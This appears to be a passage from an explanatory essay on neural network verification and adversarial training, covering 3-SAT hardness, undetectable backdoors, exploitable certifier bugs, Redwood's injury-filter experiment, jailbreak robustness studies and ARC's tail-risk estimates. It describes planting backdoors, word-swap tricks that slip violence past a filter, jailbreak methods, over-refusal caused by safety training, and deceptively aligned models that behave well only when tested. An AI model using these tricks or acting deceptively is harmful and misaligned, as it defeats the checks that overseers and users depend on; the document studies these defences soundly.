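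There is also a theoretical reason. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete by showing how to turn any *3-SAT* problem into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. No known method does this quickly in every case.

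Take a smaller formula, with two variables and two entries per clause:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU per clause is enough to compute whether the clause is true:

- c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- c₂ = 1 − ReLU(a − b)
- c₃ = 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1)

Let the network output the sum of the three:

| a | b | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
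| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an output of 3 is the catastrophic failure. The network fails only when a is false and b is true, which is the one assignment that satisfies the formula.

Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and a = b = ½ would produce an output of 3 as well. To prevent this, subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the output for each input x. This term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it lowers the output at a = b = ½ from 3 to 2. (Katz and colleagues use a different term, which as printed does not exclude fractional values, but the theorem holds with this one.)

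The same construction works with three entries per clause, and the problem then becomes hard. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with about 500 ReLUs, and the network is safe exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A method that could always quickly determine whether such a network is safe would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. This is true even though the guarantee is about as narrow as a guarantee can be, with one output and one forbidden value.

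NP-completeness describes how the work can grow in the worst case, and problems of modest size may still be easy. The competition includes 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and in 2025 three programs determined whether each one was safe. A fourth, PyRAT, found a counterexample for all 50 unsafe networks but proved only 9 of the 50 safe ones. A proof has to account for every input, while a counterexample is a single input that anyone can check by running the network once.

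### Training the network to be provable

Christiano responded that designers can train the model to be easier to verify. If they can choose a network that is easy to check, it doesn't matter how hard the hardest possible networks are to verify.

Ladner and colleagues describe six image networks trained to be easy to certify for uniform robustness. One of them classified 83.54% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% against changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. It left 6.58% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.37%, but the certified share fell to 60.28% and the undecided share rose to 14.33%. Training for provability works, but it leaves accuracy well below the 99.5% that the best ordinary networks reach. The loss of accuracy may be smaller when the training targets a single mistake. When Zhang and Evans trained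 a network not to mistake frogs for birds, the uncertified share fell steeply and ordinary accuracy improved.

Christiano also described what makes some proofs short. An adversary searches for one input that causes a catastrophe. What he called the *dual* of a successful attack is a list of every possible input showing that each is harmless. This list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is correspondingly hard. He proposed making the search easier by allowing attacks that no real input could carry out. If even this stronger adversary fails, no real input can cause a catastrophe, and the proof of its failure can be much shorter than the list.

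The triangle relaxation that Zhang and Evans used is an example. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The true output is always 0. The relaxation lets the adversary choose each unit's value anywhere in its triangle, which at x = 0 spans 0 to 0.5. The adversary can therefore set the first unit to 0.5 and the second to 0, making the output 0.5.

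If only outputs above 0.6 are dangerous, the stronger adversary fails, and a few inequalities prove the network safe. With a threshold of 0.1, the proof fails because the adversary succeeds, though only with an attack that cannot happen in the real network. Splitting on one unit removes the adversary's extra freedom but gives the proof two cases instead of one. Both units equal x when x is positive and zero when x is negative, so the output is 0 in either case. A wide safety margin also helps because the proof can then allow a stronger adversary, and so can be shorter.

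Other kinds of proof correspond to giving the adversary other extra powers. In a sum-of-squares proof, for example, the adversary only needs to produce an object that passes certain consistency checks for being a probability distribution over attacks. It doesn't have to produce a real distribution or a real attack.

Christiano's proposal for verifying without a written specification, described earlier, also relies on such impossible attacks. The result would not be a traditional certificate, because its meaning would be partly statistical.

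### Faults that someone has planted

A hostile trainer can instead make a network's worst failure as hard to find as possible. A *backdoor* is a hidden fault that lets the person who planted it change the network's answer at will. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such faults can be undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

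The first construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes the answer if it does. A trainer who had sold such a network to a hospital could hide a signature in the faintest details of a malignant scan so that the network classifies it as benign. Nobody without the key can find an input that triggers the component, because that would require forging a signature.

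Anyone with a verifier that settled every question quickly could use it to break this scheme. They could check whether one half of the input region contains a trigger, then repeat the check on smaller and smaller parts until they found one. So if the signatures are secure, no such verifier exists.

Someone who examines the weights might still notice the added component. The second construction hides the fault even from someone who has the complete network and its training data. It applies to a family of methods that learn from randomly chosen features of the input. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers.

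A buyer can avoid such faults by accepting only networks that come with a proof, since a sound verifier never certifies a property that the backdoor breaks. But honest networks may fail this test too. In the second construction, no efficient procedure can tell an honest network from a backdoored one, so no efficient verifier can be sound and also reliably certify the honest one. The supplier would have to train a different kind of network and plan for the proof from the start.

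In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for conditions under which a defender can succeed. They restricted the attacker by choosing the trigger at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must produce a function that gives a different answer from the original function on the trigger but agrees with it almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input and must judge whether the input is the trigger.

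If computing power is unlimited, the defender can win when the two functions disagree rarely enough. The richer the class of possible functions, the rarer the disagreements must be. If computing power is limited, the defender can still win whenever functions of that class can be learned efficiently from examples. The defender labels fresh random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two on the doubtful input. The trigger is so rare that the new function is unlikely to pick up the fault.

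For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning. But the researchers proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for arbitrary programs of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so the positive results do not extend to neural networks in general. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2025 that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern.

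### Errors in the certifiers

Verifiers can contain bugs. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team supplied 50 false properties with counterexamples that ordinary attacks have difficulty finding. One program reported proofs for 12 of them and another for 18, and both received points for these answers. On the CIFAR-100 task, a program called NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200, but 19 of those counted as wrong when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

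Mistakes like these matter more when an attacker can exploit them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such flaws in an existing certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks, the program mentioned earlier that wrongly certified most of the MNIST test images.

The first flaw was a bug that miscalculated the Lipschitz constant when a network had very small weights. The researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last layer, which leaves the overall sensitivity almost unchanged. The tiny weights caused the program to certify nearly all the test images, but the researchers found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 of them. Someone could use this trick to publish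 a fragile network that appears highly robust.

The second flaw was that the program certified the answer at any radius when an input's scores were all equal, although a tie is the least stable result possible. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and the researchers did so for networks trained on three image datasets. The third flaw was that rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights into zero. The program then treated the network as if no change to the input could affect it.

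Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs that code meets its specification. Here the specification is that if the program certifies an answer at radius e, the network gives the same answer for every input within distance e of the original. For each pair of classes, the program computes an upper limit L on how fast the gap between their scores can change. It certifies an answer only if the winning class leads every other class by more than e·L for that pair. A targeted guarantee would require checking only the pairs that matter, such as "malignant" against "benign".

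The proof rules out all three flaws. The program calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and it replaces the usual method of estimating the Lipschitz constant, which can give too low a value, with one that never does. But the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Some rounding problems also remain, because the specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while networks in use round their results. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a network to exploit that difference.

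## What happened when adversarial training was aimed at one grave failure?

A verifier requires an exact description of the failure, and nobody can write "this sentence injures someone" as a set of inequalities. When only people can recognise a failure, designers can still search for examples and train the network on them. But if they care about one grave failure, the adversary has to search for that failure specifically.

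### Rewarding the adversary for severity

Let H(x, f(x)) be the severity of the harm when the network gives output f(x) on input x, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. The training objective becomes:

min over θ of { E [ L(θ, x, y) ] + λ · max over x in S of H(x, f(x)) }

The first term is the average loss on ordinary data, which keeps the network useful. The second is the worst harm the adversary can provoke, and λ determines how much usefulness the designers will give up to reduce it. An adversary rewarded for any error will look for the errors that are easiest to cause, but this one gets almost no reward for trivial errors.

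If the network is a filter that blocks any text scoring above a threshold t, the adversary looks for the most harmful text that scores below t. The scale of H matters a great deal because, if H can only be 0 or 1, a bruise counts as much as a death and is probably easier to disguise.

The adversary can cause any number of failures during training. *Learning with catastrophes* describes a batch version of Christiano's model in which catastrophes carry no penalty until training is over.

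### A filter for injuries in stories

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this kind of adversarial training. They built a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and they counted it as a catastrophe if the fourth sentence introduced an injury. They chose injuries because non-experts can recognise them and fairly small models can do the task.

Their definition covered any new injury to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. It also covered sentences revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. On AXRP, Ziegler defended using a catastrophe that only people can judge. He argued that researchers with an automatic test might be tempted to run it far more often than they could in a realistic case.

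The system had two parts. A generator with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored each one for injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times. Only the classifier received adversarial training, which took place in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories from scratch. They could see the classifier's score and could submit a story if it described an injury but scored below 5%.
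2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those stories. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed, and people labelled them.
3. Contractors rewrote violent passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it.

Ziegler and colleagues give an example from the third round, in which the narrator expects to search through more than a hundred bodies. Small changes, including replacing "binoculars" with "rifle", "rubble" with "overgrowth" and "search" with "ravage", cut the score from 67% to 6.6% in 15 minutes, although the text still included the bodies.

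| Source of the labelled passages | Training passages | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with generated endings | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed one fan-fiction passage for every adversarial passage they added, so any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

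### A very strict threshold

Ziegler and colleagues set their classifier to block any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, rather than the usual 50%. They had people compare pairs of endings, then chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that readers would prefer the filtered ending at least 48% of the time.

They then tested each classifier on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. A preference of 50% in the table means filtering did not affect quality.

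| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless passages blocked | Preference for filtered endings | Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 3.0 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 4.9 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 3.4 |
| After round 3 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2.2 |

The last column is higher than a simple count would be, because violent scenes give the filter more chances to fail. If it accepts only one in 20 continuations of a fight, the system generates about 20, and the filter could miss an injury in any of them. The researchers therefore gave such a scene 20 times the weight of one where the filter accepts everything.

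Without a filter, about 2,400 endings in 100,000 contained an injury. The strict threshold cut that rate by a factor of roughly 800 before any adversarial training. The later differences are based on two or three missed injuries, far too few to show whether adversarial training helped or hurt on ordinary stories.

Blocking a quarter of harmless text had almost no downside because the generator could write another sentence, and most stories can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler expected strict thresholds to have greater drawbacks on tasks that allow less freedom. The drawbacks would also be greater in a filter for incoming material. For example, a mail filter that blocked a quarter of harmless messages would be useless, since it cannot get a replacement from the sender.

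### How much harder the filter was to attack

Before the classifier had any adversarial training, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. After all three rounds of training, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training had mostly removed old weaknesses without adding new ones.

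Doubling the time an attacker needs is a real improvement, but far from enough to prevent catastrophic failures. At 26 minutes each, one person can still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The low failure rate on ordinary stories doesn't show how easily an attacker can find failures. The researchers would have had to label about 30,000 randomly sampled endings, for around $10,000, to find one failure of the original filter, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

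The failures seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The worst attack on the original classifier described someone losing their only hand, while the worst on the final one implied that a character's father had died earlier.

The outcome depended on who was attacking. After about an hour with the tool, a Redwood researcher got a sentence past the filter in which a man's heart exploded and he died instantly. A similar sentence, in which eyes exploded, took about 40 minutes to find. The classifier gave the second sentence a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

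### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood's researchers first presented these results as progress and later said their tone had been too positive. They had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and Ziegler called the outcome "a little bit disappointing" on AXRP. Because flaws in their procedure could explain much of the result, they did not regard it as proof that adversarial training fails.

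The classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At the ordinary 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in a validation set as harmless, although about two thirds contained an injury. The extra protection must therefore have come mostly from small increases in very low scores. The researchers blamed the small model and the small number of examples.

They also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Passages rewritten word by word read oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd prose without getting better at recognising injuries. This would explain why the training helped against similar attacks but made no measurable difference on ordinary stories.

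The contractors' instructions departed furthest from the targeted objective because, in effect, they allowed H to be only 0 or 1. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote passages that only just qualified. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test passages, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

Standard training rewards a classifier as much for raising a violent passage's score from 50% to 100% as from 1% to 2%, although only the second change matters when the threshold is 2%. Ziegler and colleagues tried loss functions that focused on scores near the threshold and gave more weight to missed injuries, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the others. A loss function can only reweight the examples in the training data, and the contractors had supplied few clear, severe failures.

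### Would the proposed remedies work?

Redwood's first proposal was to reward contractors for the most severe failures they could find, and to give them better tools to find them. Ziegler added on AXRP that designers should test against a narrow definition of catastrophe but train against a wider one, to leave a safety margin. On this view, borderline injuries are useful for training but should not count as failures when the system is tested.

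Later work offers some indirect support. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 attacks for each of many harmful requests and trained a language model on 16 per request. Training on the 16 most effective attacks let the model resist 78% of new attacks, while training on the 16 least effective let it resist 39%. Training on just one highly effective attack per request let it resist 46%. However, the least effective attacks had mostly not worked even against an unprotected model, so the experiment compares failures of the model with non-failures rather than grave failures with mild ones.

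The second proposal was to retrain more often. Redwood updated its classifier only once while collecting passages with the tool, and contractors used the same few tricks repeatedly. Frequent updates would have blocked those tricks and forced contractors to find others.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) updated their classifier often. In each round, they used a program to attack the current classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and retrained the classifier on a mixture of attacks and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. This is much better than Redwood's result, but the attacker could only add ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text, whereas Redwood's contractors could write anything.

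A program can attack thousands of times for the price of a few hours of human work, but only if successful attacks can be detected automatically. Howe and colleagues could assume that adding ten tokens to spam would not turn it into ordinary mail, but Redwood could not assume that rewriting a story would leave its correct label unchanged. Redwood tried training a language model to find passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but these were often harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly blocked, and the model kept producing similar examples.

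Redwood's third proposal was to redefine the task so that only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, but the team turned instead to simpler tasks where a program could check for failures. An adviser later said that they had worked on this for several months, made less progress than they wanted, and stopped.

### Was the goal too ambitious?

Outside critics thought the failure was predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade failing to defend networks against much weaker attackers, and Redwood had let its attackers write any text. The critics thought more reading beforehand would have shown that the approach was unlikely to be enough.

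The adviser disagreed about the choice of problem. He argued that ambitious research often looks doomed in hindsight and that the real mistakes were in execution. Redwood had taken on two hard problems at once, an unrestricted attacker and a catastrophe that only people could judge, when it mainly cared about the first. But he conceded that unfamiliarity with earlier research had slowed the follow-up work. The disappointing results on simpler tasks lend some support to the critics, since the unrestricted attacker was still hard to resist without the human judge.

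In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give a general reason for restricting attackers, which is that an unrestricted attacker can typically get past any defence. With an image classifier, for example, the attacker can replace one picture with another. The researchers therefore consider unrestricted attacks more useful as a check on an evaluation than as a model of a realistic threat.

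That argument is weaker against a targeted guarantee. If an attacker replaces a violent story with a peaceful one, the filter is right to pass it. To cause a failure, the attacker must write something that is still violent. Redwood's threat model therefore did not make a successful defense impossible by definition, though it left an enormous number of texts to search.

### Severity in the training of deployed models

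OpenAI has since used severity to train models for the public. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it. GPT-5 learned from a reward that depends on the answer itself:

r = h · s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0, a borderline violation has s between 0 and 1, and an answer that follows the rules has s = 1. A safe overview with h = 0.6 earns 0.6, more than a detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5. The model therefore has a reason to give partial help instead of refusing.

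Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 on 620 prompts related to biological weapons. Of the answers that broke the rules, 14.7% of GPT-5's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These models differ in more than their safety training, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in that. Human reviewers compared the pair on a wider set of prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe for the model trained with the new method, and found its answers more helpful.

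The reward penalizes severe violations less than it seems to, because the worst possible answer earns zero, the same as a useless one. Suppose an overview is certain to earn 0.6, while a detailed answer earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader finds a severe violation. The detailed answer has the higher expected reward if the chance of a severe violation is below 40%. If a severe violation earned −10 instead, that limit would be about 3.6%.

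Other researchers grade failures more explicitly. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) sets a penalty of 3 for advice that could harm the patient, 2 for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for missing an important question. If several related failures occur together, only the largest penalty applies. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model to rank answers by the severity of their violations. Such a model could provide the scale that Redwood's contractors lacked.

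These methods make typical failures milder. Yuan and colleagues took their main test prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use and did not measure how long a determined attacker would need to get a highly dangerous answer.

### Do larger models resist attacks better?

Redwood expected larger models to learn more from the same number of attacks. Howe and colleagues tested this with classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Size alone did not reliably protect them. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

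With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, as Redwood had hoped. But they needed more computation in total, because a larger model uses more to process each example.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, when the defender's computation doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much. For example, if the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, the attacker would need only twice as much to match four times as much training. The attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides double their computation.

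Increasing model size helped the defender more than the attacker, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This prediction extrapolates beyond the models they tested and, like the CIFAR-10 formulas, weights every error equally.

More recent studies of chat models also find that size alone does not make a model robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones took more computation to attack but were not correspondingly more robust. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that size did not predict robustness. The models' ranking also changed with the definition of a successful attack.

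### Does the protection extend to new attacks?

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers to resist attacks that add tokens to the end of a text, then tested them against the same kind of attack placed earlier. Large models kept most of their protection when the tokens came just before the end, while small models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

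Chat models show the same weakness against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give answers it has learned to refuse. *MixAT* (2025) combined two kinds of attack during training and reported that the protection generalised well across a wide range of attacks. Hu and colleagues then tried a new attack on a model trained this way. The attack starts from a harmful answer and uses a second language model, which can fill in missing text, to write a prompt likely to precede that answer.

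Hu and colleagues also trained models on this new kind of prompt while perturbing the numbers that represent the words, a method they call DAT. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each attack got a model to fulfil. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered.

| Model and training | Optimised tokens | New attack | Best of five attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
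|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92 | 99 | 100 | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 5 | 75 | 75 | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 5 | 14 | 18 | 46.4% |

DAT is a clear improvement, but the comparison favours it because its training prompts came from the same method as the new attack. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on those prompts without the added disturbances, an attack that tries many random variations of a request still succeeded 88% of the time.

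*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides stronger evidence of transfer. It adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. Training only on plainly worded harmful requests, with no disguised ones, blocked an average of 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% after training on three kinds of attack. But these are averages, and a real attacker would concentrate on the attacks that got through.

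Even the better results may be too optimistic, because a low success rate for automatic attacks may overstate a model's robustness. Schwinn and colleagues point out that skilled people still outperform these attacks on language models. Similarly, Redwood's own researcher found far worse failures than its contractors had.

### The cost in needless refusals

Adversarial training made the chat models refuse many more harmless requests. With DAT, the share of harmless prompts that the models answered fell by about 20 percentage points for Llama and 28 for Qwen. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a designer who checked only that test would have missed this. AttentionSwitch wrongly refused about 10% of prompts in its own test of excessive caution.

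When Redwood's filter wrongly rejected a sentence, the system could generate another, which hid the false alarm from the user. This doesn't work when a chat model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one, because every proper answer would look dangerous too. OpenAI's reward reduces the problem by encouraging partial answers, which are more useful than refusals but may still leave out details that someone legitimately needs.

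Limiting adversarial training to the most dangerous requests should reduce needless refusals, because fewer harmless requests resemble them. Hu and colleagues did not test this, since they trained their models on a broad collection of harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring each type of harm separately instead of combining copyright, toxicity and dangerous instructions in one score. Researchers could measure the effect of narrower training by training one copy of a model against the whole collection and another against only its most dangerous part, then comparing how often each refuses harmless requests.

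## What can be done about failures too rare to find?

Adversarial training can only correct failures that someone finds, and a search that finds none does not rule them out. A model with a true failure rate of p passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so if the model passes every test, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 3/n.

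After 100,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, which still allows 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Redwood's filter missed two or three injuries in a test of that size, so even this limit does not apply to it. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion clean tests. The same arithmetic applies to statistical certificates for conversations with language models.

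Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calculates the risk differently, by first assuming that every failure rate is equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is then m/(m + n + 1). That is about one half when there are as many uses as tests, and 99.99% for a billion uses after 100,000 tests. The assumption is pessimistic because it gives very little weight to tiny failure rates.

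Both calculations also assume that inputs in real use come from the same source as the test inputs. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs or when the model can distinguish tests from real use. Researchers have responded by making the adversary's search easier and by estimating the failure rate without finding a failure.

### Describing an input without producing it

Hubinger takes an example from Christiano in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody had managed to factor it. No adversary could write such an input, so adversarial training would never expose the failure. But the model could still fail in use if someone published the factors.

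In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs to make the adversary's search easy without making it much harder for the model to behave acceptably on all of them. These aims conflict. For example, "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" is easy to think of, but no model could behave well on it, because the failure is part of the description.

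The goal is a targeted guarantee, since Hubinger counts honest mistakes and useless answers as acceptable. To resolve the conflict, he weights each description by how likely it is to apply. If x is an input that the model meets in use and α is the adversary's description, the acceptability penalty is:

P(x fits α) · P(the model behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α)

If one input in a million contained the factors, and the model then did harm 90% of the time, the penalty would be 0.9 in a million. Far-fetched descriptions add almost nothing to the penalty, so nobody has to write rules about which ones to allow. If both probabilities are right, the penalty cannot exceed the true failure rate, and it equals that rate if the description covers every failure.

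But the adversary could now offer "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". The second probability is then 1 and the first is the failure rate, so the adversary has contributed nothing and the whole difficulty is estimating that rate.

Hubinger gives that task to an amplified copy of the model, which has human help and tools for inspecting the model's internals. The copy has to predict how the model would act on inputs that nobody can produce. This requires understanding how the model works internally, which Hubinger considers the core problem. He thinks the approach is unlikely to work unless that problem is solved. An overseer built from an untrustworthy model would also be untrustworthy, so he suggests using an earlier version that people already trust. His proposal includes no experiments.

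### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training also removes the need to find an input. The attacker leaves the text alone and changes the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat a language model as two functions in sequence. The first, f, turns the text x into activations, and the second, g, turns activations into an answer. If δ is the attacker's change and y is the desired answer, the objective is:

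min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

In this basic form, the attacker looks for any change that makes the desired answer unlikely. In the targeted form, the attacker picks the δ, no longer than ε, that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), where ỹ is a particular harmful answer. The model then trains to give the harmless answer y despite that change. Each training example therefore usually needs a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one.

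The attack works on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It finds δ by repeated small steps, as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels. This is far easier than searching through texts because activations, unlike words, vary continuously.

However, the attacker can create activations that no text produces. If ε were large enough, an attacker could replace the activations of a malignant scan with those of a benign one. The later layers would then receive the same input for both scans, so the network could only avoid the forbidden answer by calling every scan malignant. If ε is small, a real attack may move the activations further than training did. Designers cannot tell from ε alone which real inputs it covers. The search for δ can also miss the worst case, so the training does not certify the network even against changes within ε.

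Chat models trained by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues offer indirect evidence that such disturbances help, since training on attack prompts alone protected models much less. But those disturbances act where the text enters the network, not deeper inside it.

### Estimating a rate from the network's structure

Since relaxed adversarial training comes down to estimating a probability, one can also tackle the estimate directly. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that includes Christiano, has made this a research programme. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the quantity to estimate as

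P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D,

where M is the model, D is a probability distribution over inputs, and C is a detector that outputs 1 if the model's action is catastrophic.

Suppose C flags an action only when 20 internal features are strong at once, and each feature is strong on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the failure rate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Testing could not measure a rate this low, but we can estimate it immediately from the network's structure. But if a single cause switched on all 20 features, the true rate would instead be one in a hundred.

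A more systematic version uses the input distribution to compute the means, variances and correlations of the first layer's activations, then replaces their true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same statistics. It repeats this for each layer up to the output.

The Alignment Research Center itself considers this framework flawed, because each step discards information about how the network computed its activations. Its example is a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always do, but a method that treats each result as a separate coin flip estimates the probability of a 1 at 50%.

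No fast method can be accurate for every network, for the same reason that no known verifier is always fast. But we can sometimes make a reasonable guess when a proof is out of reach. For example, a clause in a 3-SAT problem is true for seven of the eight settings of its three variables. If the clauses were independent, a formula with three of them would be true for (7/8)³, or about 67%, of all settings. For one such formula with five variables, the actual figure is 62.5%.

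For 400 clauses, the same rule gives about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, although deciding whether any setting satisfies such a formula can be very hard. The rule is right on average for random formulas but can be badly wrong for a deliberately chosen one, and a trained network's weights aren't random either. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to start from an estimate for a random network and correct it step by step, using the record of how training changed the weights.

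Rough estimates might be good enough for one important danger, a *deceptively aligned* model, which hides a harmful goal and behaves well whenever it believes it is being tested. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave. Even if this happened only once in a trillion tests, a harmless model would cause a complicated catastrophe by chance far less often, so the estimate would only need to separate two very different rates. Like Redwood's argument about catastrophes that take skill, this reasoning does not extend to filters.

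### A contest between estimates

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates in cases where they could determine the true probability. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and the rare event was a model ranking a particular target token as the most likely next token. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Python code, with each token drawn independently at random.

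To learn the true rates, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs from each source through each model. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated a rate of zero.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a source that makes the failure common, then corrects for the difference from the original source. Suppose a model fails only when three particular tokens appear together, and each appears independently with probability 1/1,000. The failure rate is then one in a billion. If the tester raises each probability to 1/2, one input in eight causes the failure. Each of these inputs is (1/500)³ times as likely under the original source, so it counts as 8 billionths of a failure. The estimated failure rate is one eighth of 8 billionths, or one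 billionth, which matches the original rate.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways to find a suitable source. One adjusts each position in the text separately, using gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

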